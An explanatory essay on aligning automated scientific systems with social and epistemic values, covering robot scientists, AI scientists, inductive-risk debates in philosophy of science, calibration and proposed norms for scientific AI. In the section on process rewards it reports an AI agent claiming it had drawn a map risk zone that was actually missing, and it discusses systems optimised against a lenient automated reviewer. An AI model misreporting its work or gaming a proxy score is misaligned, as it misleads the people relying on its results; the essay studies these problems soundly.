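# Aligning Automated Scientific Systems with Social Values, and How This Differs from Aligning General-Purpose AI

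## What are automated scientific systems, and what would it mean to align them?

An automated scientific system carries out several steps of research, from choosing hypotheses to reporting results, with limited human direction. Some run robots in a laboratory, while others work only on computers, where an experiment consists of writing and running code. The newest kind, the AI scientist, uses large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text) to plan the work, operate tools and write up the findings. Value alignment means making a system's goals and actions fit the values it ought to serve. For a system that does research, those values include truth and honest reporting, as well as society's expectations of science, such as safety, fairness and the consent of the people being studied.

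### From DENDRAL to the AI scientists

In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a real scientific problem on which to study how hypotheses are formed. The biologist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks molecules apart and sorts the fragments by mass. NASA was preparing to look for life on Mars, and Lederberg wanted a way to identify uncatalogued compounds there. Their program, DENDRAL, listed every way the rules of chemical bonding allow a given set of atoms to connect, then used chemists' rules of thumb to discard the unlikely ones. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, a history by members of the project, call it the first application of AI to a problem of scientific reasoning. They stress that the problem was narrow and had a clear measure of success. Much of the difficulty with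 later systems comes from working on problems that lack such a measure.

DENDRAL only interpreted data that people gave it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits Adam, a robotic laboratory from King's own research group, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them physically. Adam began work on yeast at the end of 2005. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs, with less reasoning about explicit hypotheses and more emphasis on screening candidate compounds efficiently. King traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve. In these laboratories, software chooses each round of experiments based on the results of the last, and machines carry them out. This lineage is open to dispute, since Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, describe chemistry systems from the 1980s that already adjusted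 their own next run, one of them to raise the yield of a reaction.

Tobias and Wahab also set out a five-level scale of autonomy. At level 4, a person supplies the initial hypotheses, goals and plans, and the system revises the hypotheses as results arrive. Adam and Eve are at this level, as is A-Lab, a laboratory in California that plans and carries out the synthesis of inorganic powders and succeeded with 71 to 74% of its target materials. At level 5, a person would set only high-level goals. As of July 2025, Tobias and Wahab knew of no laboratory that had reached this level.

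Automation has moved faster in research done on computers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners that does machine-learning research in four phases. It generates ideas and discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the experimental code, drafts a paper in the usual conference format, and passes the draft to an automated reviewer. In 2025, with the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and one of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance. The team withdrew it under a rule they had set beforehand. People selected the most promising outputs at each stage but did not alter the papers.

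By September 2026 the claims were much larger. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues) reports that a Google system improved on the best human result in 86 of 107 problems from recent publications, by 25.2% on average across the set. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a successor to The AI Scientist that can work as an assistant or alone, and says that fully autonomous research agents still explore too narrow a range of ideas and chase short-term gains.

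Both of those systems do computational research, where tests are cheap and results come back quickly. Automation is harder in biology. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, finds that the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine, because each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden are still making progress, and have added language models to Eve and set it to work on yeast. But King, the project's senior scientist, told Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, that people remain essential for setting research priorities and for ethical oversight.

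Most AI scientists share a basic design. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four parts: a planner, which breaks a problem into tasks; a memory, which holds earlier results and background knowledge; an action space, which is the set of actions the system can take, such as searching the web or running an instrument; and a verifier, which checks the output before the system goes on. The planner of Coscientist, a chemistry system, had only four commands: search the web, run code, consult technical documentation and perform an experiment. The design matters for alignment because developers can constrain each part. For example, they can give the planner instructions, remove an action or add an ethical test to the verifier.

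### One research loop, and where values enter

Adam is a good system for following a whole loop because its builders documented it closely and yeast genetics seems about as free of moral questions as research can be. The account here comes from *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010).

Biologists knew that certain enzymes exist in yeast but not which genes encode them, and people gave Adam the task of finding those genes. Yeast suited the robot because it grows fast, takes up little room and has a large literature. Those are practical reasons, but choosing a question also determines whose problem gets the laboratory's time. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024), a survey by fourteen researchers including King, points out that picking a research question means weighing the needs of society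 or the interests of the scientific community. It adds that, because those needs change, there is a case for always keeping people involved.

Adam's software formed hypotheses by taking an enzyme with no known yeast gene, looking up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, and searching for the most similar sequences in yeast. Each match became a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene encodes that enzyme. Any such procedure favours some ideas over others. For example, the novelty filter in The AI Scientist throws out ideas that resemble published work, so it also throws out replications, the repeat studies by which scientists find out whether a published result holds. Somebody has to decide whether excluding replications is acceptable.

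Adam's software then predicted that, if the hypothesis was right, a yeast strain without the gene would grow differently when given a certain nutrient. To test this, the robot grew that strain and ordinary yeast side by side, with and without the nutrient, and measured how cloudy each sample became. It could set up a thousand such experiments in a day. Few people object to experiments on yeast, but the same kind of automation is already used in experiments on people, through tools such as AutoRA, which Musslick and colleagues describe as linking automated experimental design to online recruitment platforms. When a system chooses experiments on people, its choices also affect the participants' consent, privacy and risk.

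In the analysis step, Adam's software smoothed the growth curves, extracted quantities such as growth rate, and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. It confirmed 12 of 20 hypotheses. It also reached one wrong conclusion. Tests with 11 nutrients seemed to show that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase. But the gene helps regulate metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam's model of the cell could not represent that kind of regulation. Some evidence suggests that the gene may do both. The value judgement in this step is how much evidence to require. Mislabelling a yeast gene wastes some of other biologists' time, whereas the same error about a drug's safety could kill someone, so it would be odd to require the same level of proof for both. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or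 rejecting a hypothesis, together with the harm each error does.

The last step is the report. Adam's builders recorded its investigations in a formal language, as a tree of more than 10,000 linked elements, so that others could see how each conclusion arose. An AI scientist writes in prose and can choose which failures to mention, whom to credit and how confident to sound. Researchers must also decide whether to publish the report. Yamada and colleagues withdrew their successful paper because they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing it.

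### The vocabulary of alignment

Value alignment involves two problems. The moral and political problem is deciding which values the system should serve and who gets to choose them. The technical problem is building those values into the system, which remains even if the developer knows what they should be.

The technical problem shows up in how researchers write down the goal of an automated scientist. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, give a formula for a fully autonomous one. The system should choose its actions so as to maximise the expected value of

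I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …

where Iₜ is, for example, the information that step t yields about the system's current hypotheses, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later gains count for less. The formula has no term for harm. A bit of information about how a virus spreads counts the same whether it helps to design a vaccine or a weapon. Wei and colleagues do not ignore the matter, but they handle it outside the formula: the human scientist supplies goals that embed safety, reproducibility and ethical limits, and steps in when the system drifts. Everything then depends on how well those goals capture what people want.

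In practice, a system works towards a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people actually want but seldom captures it completely. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, when students study for the test, their scores can become a less reliable measure of what they have learned.

The automated reviewer in The AI Scientist shows how this can arise in research. Yamada and colleagues used its scores to compare versions of their system, and they report that on papers from 2025 it had the same balanced accuracy as human reviewers, 66%. But the two made different kinds of errors. Human reviewers in an earlier experiment accepted 17% of the papers that the reference decisions rejected, and rejected 52% of those that the reference decisions accepted. For the automated reviewer, these rates were 52% and 17%.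 It is therefore far more lenient, and a developer who optimises a system against a lenient reviewer may get higher scores without getting better science.

Developers have two well-known ways of training values into general-purpose AI models, which serve many kinds of user and on which most AI scientists run. The first is training on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the main model until its answers score well on those predictions. The raters' approval is itself a proxy for the quality of an answer, and a weak one where they cannot check the work. The second method, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as "constitutional AI", starts from written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and AI judgements based on the same list replace many of the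 human comparisons. People can then inspect the intended values, though a principle such as "avoid harm" still needs interpreting in each new case.

### Musslick and colleagues on societal norms

Musslick and colleagues write that the risk of biased and harmful outcomes in automated science calls for the "value alignment with broader societal norms" of automated processes. They warn that automated systems can inherit bias from their makers and their data, then spread it quickly. Their examples include discriminatory face recognition and the automated recruitment of research participants. Automation could also make it easier for malicious people to develop chemical or biological weapons. And when a discovery does harm, it is unclear whether the system's creator, its user, or whoever acted on the result should be held responsible.

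Musslick and colleagues also suggest that bias may be easier to correct in a machine than in a person, for instance by using more varied data. Their firmest recommendation is for an external framework that can hold the organisations building these systems to account, because those organisations often write the systems' ethical guidelines themselves.

The passage leaves open the hardest question, which is what an automated scientist should be aligned with. "Societal norms" could mean the law, public opinion or the professional standards of scientists, and these do not always agree. Societal norms may also conflict with science's own norms, some of which exist to protect research from social pressure.

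### Three layers of norm

The aims of inquiry are truth, knowledge and understanding. Musslick and colleagues list description, prediction, explanation and control of the natural world, and they note that research can achieve one of these without another. A complex model may predict new materials very accurately without helping scientists understand why the materials are stable. That may not matter much in engineering, but they argue that in basic science, human understanding may be more important than the extra accuracy. Some researchers now propose a field called "scientific alignment" to make AI serve the aims and norms of science.

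The rules of honest conduct govern how researchers treat evidence and one another. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in 1942, in four norms:

- *Universalism*: scientists judge a claim on the evidence, whoever makes it.
- *Communism*, which later writers often call communality: findings belong to everyone, so scientists share them.
- *Disinterestedness*: scientists answer to the search for knowledge ahead of private gain.
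- *Organised scepticism*: the community tests every claim and withholds belief until the evidence is in.

In Merton's account, scientific norms hold because rivals and colleagues check the work and scientists who are caught cheating lose standing, not because scientists are unusually virtuous. An AI scientist has no career to lose, so whoever builds or uses one has to give it a reason to follow the norms in some other way.

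Society's claims on research concern what scientists study and how. They cover participants' consent, safety, fairness and public benefit, along with limits on dual-use research, which has a good purpose but could also cause serious harm through its results or methods. Developers already mix these claims with the rules of honest conduct. For example, Eliot Cowan, co-founder of the company Autoscience Institute, told Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* that the standards built into its AI scientist, Carl, include preventing plagiarism and false attribution, making results reproducible, and avoiding human subjects and sensitive data. Plagiarism and reproducibility are matters of honest conduct, while the ban on human subjects addresses society's claims by excluding a whole area of research, much of it useful.

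The layers are worth separating because a system can satisfy one and violate another. A program that discovered a new nerve agent, tested it rigorously and published every detail would add to knowledge and report it honestly, but it would still have done something terrible. A program that invented data in a malaria study would be reporting false results, even though it was working on a problem that society badly wants solved. Sometimes the layers conflict directly, as when Merton's norm of sharing requires scientists to publish findings but the danger of misuse is a reason to withhold them.

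## Could an automated scientist simply report the facts and leave values to others?

A developer might hope to avoid most of these conflicts by having the system find out what is true and leaving people to decide what to do about it. This hope rests on the value-free ideal, which holds that moral, social and political values should play no part in judging whether a hypothesis is true. Under this ideal, those values may still influence other decisions, such as which questions to research and how to treat human subjects. Epistemic values, such as accuracy and consistency, may inform the judgement itself because they are supposed to be guides to truth. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas connects the ideal with philosophers who wanted to keep science above the cultural divisions of the 1930s and 1940s, and who therefore held that hypotheses should be tested by reason and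 evidence alone.

Reporting only the facts is difficult because testing a hypothesis always leaves some gap between evidence and theory, as Douglas (2009) explains in the *Introduction* to *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. Somebody has to decide when the gap is small enough to ignore, and critics of the value-free ideal think this decision requires ethical judgment.

### Rudner's argument

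The classic statement comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of"). Other writers had already argued that science involves values because scientists choose their problems and bring their prejudices to their work. Rudner thought this argument too weak, because a defender of the ideal can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that a good scientist tries to keep prejudice out. He argued instead that scientists make a value judgement within the scientific method itself, when they accept a hypothesis.

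Since no hypothesis is ever completely verified, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, and Rudner meant serious in the ordinary ethical sense. In Rudner's examples, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient takes stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not faulty. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously asked the question in those terms.

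The philosopher Carl Hempel later coined the term "inductive risk." According to *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000), he held that a rule for accepting hypotheses has no clear meaning until someone has assigned a value to each possible outcome, correct or mistaken.

### How much evidence is enough?

Assigning a loss to each outcome gives a simple rule. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the hypothesis is true. (This is different from the "p-value" in statistics, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect.) Suppose a correct verdict causes no loss, accepting a false hypothesis causes a loss A, and rejecting a true one causes a loss R.

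Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)A. Rejecting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is pR. Accepting is therefore better when

(1 − p)A < pR

Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + R), and so the scientist should accept when

p > A / (A + R)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters. In an invented example, the hypothesis is "this chemical is harmless" and the evidence makes it 95% probable. A is the harm if people use the chemical and it poisons them. R, set here at one unit, is the loss if they give up a useful product that was safe.

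| Loss ratio, A to R | Threshold | Expected loss from accepting | Expected loss from rejecting | Verdict at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | Accept |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | Reject |

Two regulators could agree on every fact about the chemical and still make opposite decisions, because one thinks poisoning is 9 times as bad as losing the product and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad.

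In this calculation, values change the threshold but not p. A manufacturer's wish for the chemical to be harmless is not evidence that it is. Douglas insists that values may help decide how much evidence to demand, but that wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it.

### Could scientists avoid the verdict?

The most direct reply to Rudner is that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and one might be confident enough to inoculate a monkey but not a child. The losses A and R therefore belong to a particular use of the hypothesis. A scientist who accepts or rejects it for all purposes will serve either the doctor or the vet badly, and always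 applying the strictest standard would still be wrong for the vet. The problem is worse for a general scientific law, which people may rely on in countless different decisions. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let each user apply their own losses. In the chemical case, the scientist would report only the probability, 0.95.

Rudner had anticipated this move, arguing that to report a probability of 0.95 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but considered this one of the strongest objections to the view. Jeffrey also admitted that the view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to apply, and looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

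Jeffrey seems right that a person can be 95% confident of something without first accepting a second claim about their own confidence. But Rudner's point still holds in practice, because anyone who publishes the number has to decide that they have checked it enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument had flaws, but repairs it for scientists who advise governments and concludes that they cannot avoid value judgements.

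Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 with a related argument. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable*, list him among the philosophers who deny that a scientist must accept a hypothesis without qualification. The scientist can make the claim conditional or spell out its uncertainties. Instead of "this chemical is harmless", a report might state that "in rats, at these doses, we saw no large increase in tumours". Enough hedging of this kind can make the chance of error so small that its consequences hardly matter. Betz also thought that the ideal was indispensable to the political legitimacy of science. This is a serious point, because toxicologists are not elected to decide how much risk of poisoning is acceptable. But hedging makes a claim less useful. A regulator who has to permit or ban the chemical needs to judge what the rat results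 imply for people, and somebody has to take the risk of error that the hedged report avoided.

Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that they need ethics to do it. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi (1962) argued that modern statistics does not force us to treat accepting a hypothesis as acting on it. In *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Audi (1982) illustrated the distinction with Rudner's drug. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, intend to test it further, and still refuse to support its general use. The acceptance is a scientific judgement, but the scientist refuses as a responsible person.

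Levi still needed a standard for acceptance, and he looked for it in the aims of inquiry. An inquirer wants to avoid error but also wants an informative answer, and these aims conflict because the safest policy is never to conclude anything. Seidenfeld describes the rule Levi derived from this trade-off in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. The inquirer lists the k possible answers to a question, chooses a degree of boldness b between 0 and 1, and rejects every answer whose probability is below b/k. For the chemical there are two answers, "harmless" with probability 0.95 and "harmful" with probability 0.05. The rule rejects "harmful" whenever b/2 is more than 0.05, so anyone with a boldness above 0.1 accepts "harmless", whether the chemical is meant for bridge paint or baby food.

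This position is consistent and probably describes a good deal of pure science, but it has two weak points. Somebody has to choose b, and Audi notes that Levi's original reply did not settle whether the rules of inference would lead every investigator to the same threshold. The position also depends on a gap between accepting a claim and acting on it, in which a responsible person can ask the second question.

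### Choices made before any verdict

Jeffrey and Levi focused on the end of an investigation, after the evidence has been gathered. Douglas (2000) pointed out that scientists also risk error much earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

Douglas's main example is a study of dioxins, a family of toxic compounds, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. It became central to regulation. The toxicologists fed female rats different doses for two years, then counted the tumours on slides of the rats' livers. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides and reached three different counts. The first did so for the original study, the second for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and the third at the request of the paper industry in 1990. The 1990 group had a new classification system meant to make such judgements clearer,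 but its seven experts still disagreed and settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their re-evaluation.

A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is and puts the public at risk. Classing them all as malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry may pay for needless regulation. Douglas generally supports hiding from pathologists which slides came from dosed animals, but this could not fully solve the problem here. The two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so an expert could recognise those slides, which also contained most of the borderline cases.

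The lowest dose produced no detectable increase in cancer, and scientists disagreed about whether this meant that low doses were safe. The study had only 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1% increase, which would matter greatly in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that assumed none.

Douglas's examples are a stronger objection to Jeffrey's reply than Rudner's abstract argument is. If the pathologists' choices have already shaped the tumour count, a probability calculated from that count also depends on them, and the user who receives "0.95" cannot undo them. Douglas does accept that scientists need not consider social consequences where the chance of error is tiny, or where a mistake would affect nobody outside the field, as in some research on beams of atoms.

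Uygun Tunç and Tunç think the whole argument proves too little, because the fallibility of all scientific knowledge doesn't imply that social values should fill the gap between evidence and conclusion. A statistical test is only one step towards accepting a theory, and scientists usually also check a result by other methods and rule out rival explanations. If scientists instead set their standards by social values, they may close a debate too early, and they will have no agreed way to settle disputes about those values. Franco (2024), in *A Historical Perspective on Value Judgments, Value-Neutrality, and Values in Science*, traces this last worry to the original debate, in which Levi grouped values with preferences and temperament, whereas Rudner hoped for a "science of ethics" that could test them.

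Disputes over values are a fair worry when a laboratory sets its own standard privately, because readers would not know what it meant by "accepted". But the defence relies on science having time to correct itself, and automated research is likely to produce a lot of "fast science", where people need answers quickly. Uygun Tunç and Tunç themselves accept that a limited version of the inductive risk argument may cause trouble in fast science and in policy advice.

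### What changes when the judge is a machine

Human toxicologists follow conventions too, but some are stricter than others, and a strict one may catch what a lenient one let through. Copies of one automated system will make the same trade-off every time. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 chemicals and finds each of them 95% likely to be harmless. For 900 of them, accepting a harmful chemical loses 9 units and rejecting a harmless one loses 1. The other 100 will go into food, and for these the losses are 99 and 1. With a single threshold of 0.90, the system accepts them all, and the expected loss is 900 × 0.45 + 100 × 4.95 = 900 units. With a single threshold of 0.99, it rejects them all, and the expected loss is 950. Using the right threshold for each group would reduce it to 500. Jeffrey's point about the doctor and the vet applies here too, and the avoidable loss grows with the number of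 studies the system runs.

Often nobody will have deliberately chosen the threshold. Douglas observed that human researchers usually take their level of statistical significance from tradition or a software package. Rudner warned that making value decisions unconsciously leaves part of scientific method "out of control". Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), traces a learning algorithm's values to its engineers' design choices. That account works less well for an AI scientist that writes its own analysis code. It may use the 5% level simply because most papers in its training data do, in which case no engineer or scientist has considered whether 5% suits the problem.

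A loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, can also set a threshold implicitly. If a developer trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible, and counts all errors alike, then A equals R and the threshold is 0.5. Such a classifier will label a chemical harmless even when the probability that it is harmless is only 0.51. Maximising accuracy here means counting poisoning people as no worse than losing a safe product, which is a value judgement even though the goal sounds neutral. Sterkenburg recounts the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's example of a program that recognises human shapes, which can be fairly inaccurate if it switches on an office light but not if it steers a car. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that the people who design programs to predict reoffending make trade-offs that reflect values, sometimes with very different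 effects on different groups.

Sterkenburg argues that machine-learning textbooks give real epistemic reasons for preferring one algorithm to another, and that some arguments that values pervade the algorithms are too hasty. But Sterkenburg also concludes that putting those epistemic reasons into practice inevitably brings in other values.

Stopping rules deserve the same scrutiny. A program might test a chemical up to five times and stop at the first statistically significant sign of harm. If the chemical is harmless and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the program will raise one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The program might instead stop at the first clean result. If the chemical is harmful and each test has an 80% chance of detecting this, the program will wrongly clear it with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A programmer could choose either rule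 just to save laboratory time.

Machines have one advantage here, because a developer can write A and R into a settings file for anyone to inspect and change, while a pathologist may be unable to explain how they treat borderline slides. This would partly achieve Rudner's idea of objectivity, which was to be precise about the value judgements in an inquiry. It is harder with a large neural network, because people may have to infer its effective threshold from its behaviour. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that the greater the inductive risk, the more scientists should test such models against the world and require their workings to be transparent.

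### Would calibrated probabilities rescue Jeffrey's reply?

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the claims they call 95% likely, about 95% turn out to be true. A calibrated machine would remove some of the practical difficulties that Jeffrey conceded. It could attach a probability to every result, update all the probabilities when new data arrived, and work out a separate verdict for each user who supplied a loss ratio. It could also preserve ambiguity, for instance by recording that a growth on a slide is 60% likely to be malignant instead of forcing it into a category. Some AI researchers now propose systems that only estimate probabilities, which is close to Jeffrey's view of what scientists should do.

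So the reply is stronger for such a machine than for a human scientist in 1956. One remaining gap is that calibration is an average. Suppose the system rates 1,000 chemicals 95% likely to be harmless, and 950 of them are. It is perfectly calibrated at that level. But 100 of the chemicals might belong to a new class in which only 70 are harmless, while 880 of the other 900 are. The new class's 70% rate is below both thresholds in the example, so a user who trusted the 95% rating would accept chemicals they ought to reject. Somebody has to decide which groups to check separately, and it is reasonable to check most carefully where mistakes would do the most harm.

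Calibration also requires a record of cases where people eventually learned the answer. For the effect of very low doses of dioxin on human cancer, there may be no such record, and the probability will depend heavily on whether the model includes a safe threshold. The system can report results with and without a threshold, but it needs a weight for each to combine them into one number.

The largest gap concerns the decisions the system makes on its own. Jeffrey's scientist could give a doctor a probability and leave the decision to the doctor. An automated scientist has to decide whether to repeat a test, discard an odd measurement or move on to the next compound, and a probability alone does not settle any of these. Levi's separation of belief from action is also harder to maintain, because in a self-driving laboratory the software uses its conclusion from one experiment to choose the next.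 People can make the final decision themselves, and for a dangerous chemical they probably should. But for the thousands of smaller decisions along the way, they have to either tell the system in advance how bad each kind of mistake would be or accept the judgments implied by its defaults.

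## What should an automated scientist be trying to achieve?

An automated scientist needs to know what to look for, as well as how bad each mistake would be. Given a set of industrial chemicals, it could look for safe ones, a formula that predicts which ones cause tumours, or an explanation of how they cause them. A system that does well at one of these tasks may contribute nothing to the others, so its developer has to choose, usually by defining a score for the system to maximise.

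*AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers are choosing goals for these systems badly. One example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for crystals that should be stable in theory. DeepMind announced 2.2 million of them in 2023, but materials scientists described the output as largely impossible to synthesise and of little use. Another example is optimising AI scientists for conference acceptance, which is a by-product of good research rather than a measure of it.

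### Five norms for scientific AI

Thais and colleagues want a new field, scientific alignment, to work out better targets. They limit their argument to fundamental science, meaning research that tries to understand a phenomenon and not only to predict or use it. Someone who understands protein folding can say why a protein folds as it does, what would happen if part of it were different, and how the same ideas apply to another protein. To serve that aim, they propose that scientific AI should meet five norms:

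- *Traceability*: the system gives the chain of inference from evidence to conclusion, so that others can criticise and repeat the work. A correct prediction from an opaque process fails this test.
- *Coherence*: its outputs agree with one another and with established knowledge, or it points out where they do not.
- *Verifiability*: people can check its outputs against nature and against earlier results.
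- *Calibration*: it states its uncertainty accurately, and carries that uncertainty forward when one model's output feeds into another.
- *Intelligibility*: scientists can question a result and reason with it. They can find out what drives it, how it would change with different inputs, and where it stops applying.

Different fields will apply these norms differently. A chemist can verify a result by repeating the experiment, but an astronomer studying a supernova cannot repeat the event and has to look for independent lines of evidence that agree. The norms can also conflict. A forecast that averages hundreds of models may be better calibrated than a single equation but much harder to reason with. Thais and colleagues list such conflicts among the problems that still need work.

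They call building the norms into AI systems "technical alignment". "Systemic alignment" is the corresponding work on institutions, such as peer review, credit, funding and the training of young scientists. They think each depends on the other. For example, if laboratories stop training students because a well-designed AI system is cheaper, eventually nobody may be able to tell when the system is wrong. They also think that aligning general-purpose AI cannot supply these norms.

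### Which proposals have researchers tested?

The first technical proposal is a scientific constitution, which would apply constitutional AI with principles drawn from science. One suggested principle is that "conclusions should be traceable to evidence and reasoning." Thais and colleagues think science suits this method because philosophers and methodologists have already written down many scientific norms. They report no test of such a constitution and leave open whether it would improve a model's reasoning or only make the model appear to comply.

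*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI in general, with rules for weighing evidence and for deciding when the source of a claim matters. It argues that developers can filter a system's outputs for ethical violations, but that epistemic norms have to shape the reasoning itself. This makes a constitution hard to evaluate, because a model can easily learn to write "these results are preliminary" without weighing the evidence any differently.

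The second proposal is to reward sound reasoning steps as well as correct final answers. Developers call this a process reward. Thais and colleagues favour it because a correct prediction that rests on bad reasoning or a chance correlation is not scientific knowledge. This proposal also has the most experimental evidence.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, first tested three existing reward models that score the steps of AI agents analysing data. They used the models to pick the best of several attempts at each task. With 16 attempts to choose from, one model raised the agent's score from 32.67% to 40%, but taking the most common answer did at least as well. The reward models missed errors that did not crash the program. In one case, the agent said it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map, but the zone was missing. The models also penalised useful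 exploration, such as guessing a column's name, getting an error message and trying again.

Qiu and colleagues then built a specialised reward model that can run code to check the data and treats exploratory steps as neutral. It improved agents' results by 7.21% on one benchmark and 11.28% on another, which supports the idea that scientific work needs its own reward models. But the benchmarks measure task success, so the gain is evidence that the agents' answers improved and only indirect evidence that their reasoning did.

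For *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled 86,314 reasoning steps from problems in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science, and trained a reward model on most of them. To label a step, they had an AI model continue from it to a final answer several times. The step counted as sound only if enough of those attempts reached the known correct answer, and an AI judge also checked the use of tools. A mistaken assumption that usually leads to the right answer could pass this test, although Thais and colleagues want process rewards to catch that kind of error. The method also needs a known answer, which an open research question doesn't have. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) offers an alternative, a set of reproducible tasks for scoring how an agent investigates, and developers could use those scores in training.

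Calibration has had a more limited test. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes extra training that taught models from one family, Qwen3, to adjust their confidence in yes-or-no hypotheses as they read summaries of biological studies. Their calibration also improved in other subject areas. However, half the hypotheses in every area were true, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the result. In drug discovery, where most candidates fail, a model that had learned to start from 50% would be badly overconfident.

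Thais and colleagues also want tools that show whether a model's internal workings match scientific concepts. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Fear and colleagues studied a model trained to simulate physics. Fear and colleagues found internal representations that corresponded to recognisable physical features, and they could add those features to a simulation or remove them by altering the representations.

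### Boge on means and ends

These methods help a system reach a target, but somebody still has to choose the right target. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge treats this choice as a version of the value alignment problem and asks whether the objective of a system used in research matches the epistemic values of that research.

Philosophers usually count simplicity and broad scope among the marks of a good theory. Yet scientists happily gave up both for AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and its success led to a Nobel Prize. Boge starts by asking why nobody missed these qualities if they are so valuable.

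Boge separates final values, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental values, which they want because they lead to something else. The candidates for final values in science are truth, knowledge and understanding. Accuracy, simplicity and consistency are instrumental because they make a theory more likely to be true or understood, but scientists can do without one of them if they have another way to reach truth or understanding. By this standard, most of Thais and colleagues' norms are instrumental, and only intelligibility comes close to being a final value.

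The final value that takes priority depends on the research. A search for new phenomena succeeds once scientists know that a phenomenon exists, even if they cannot explain it, whereas a project to explain protein folding is finished only when somebody understands how proteins fold. Epistemic misalignment occurs when the system's objective fails to match the final value that has priority. At level one, the researchers know about the mismatch and have chosen to pursue an instrumental value instead, while at level two they do not realise there is a mismatch. Boge thinks only level two should really worry us.

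AlphaFold2 is the example of knowing misalignment. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists divide the folding problem into three questions:

1. Which forces determine the final shape?
2. How does the chain reach that shape so quickly?
3. How can one work out the shape from the sequence of amino acids?

AlphaFold2 answers only the third. Its first part uses evolutionary evidence about which amino acids tend to change together to map how they relate in space. Its second part converts the map into a three-dimensional structure. The main term in the loss function measures the average distance between the predicted and true positions of atoms, seen from many frames of reference. The other terms also reward correct geometry or the recovery of evolutionary information. No term rewards getting the forces or the order of the folding steps right, so a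 network could reach a perfect score without representing either.

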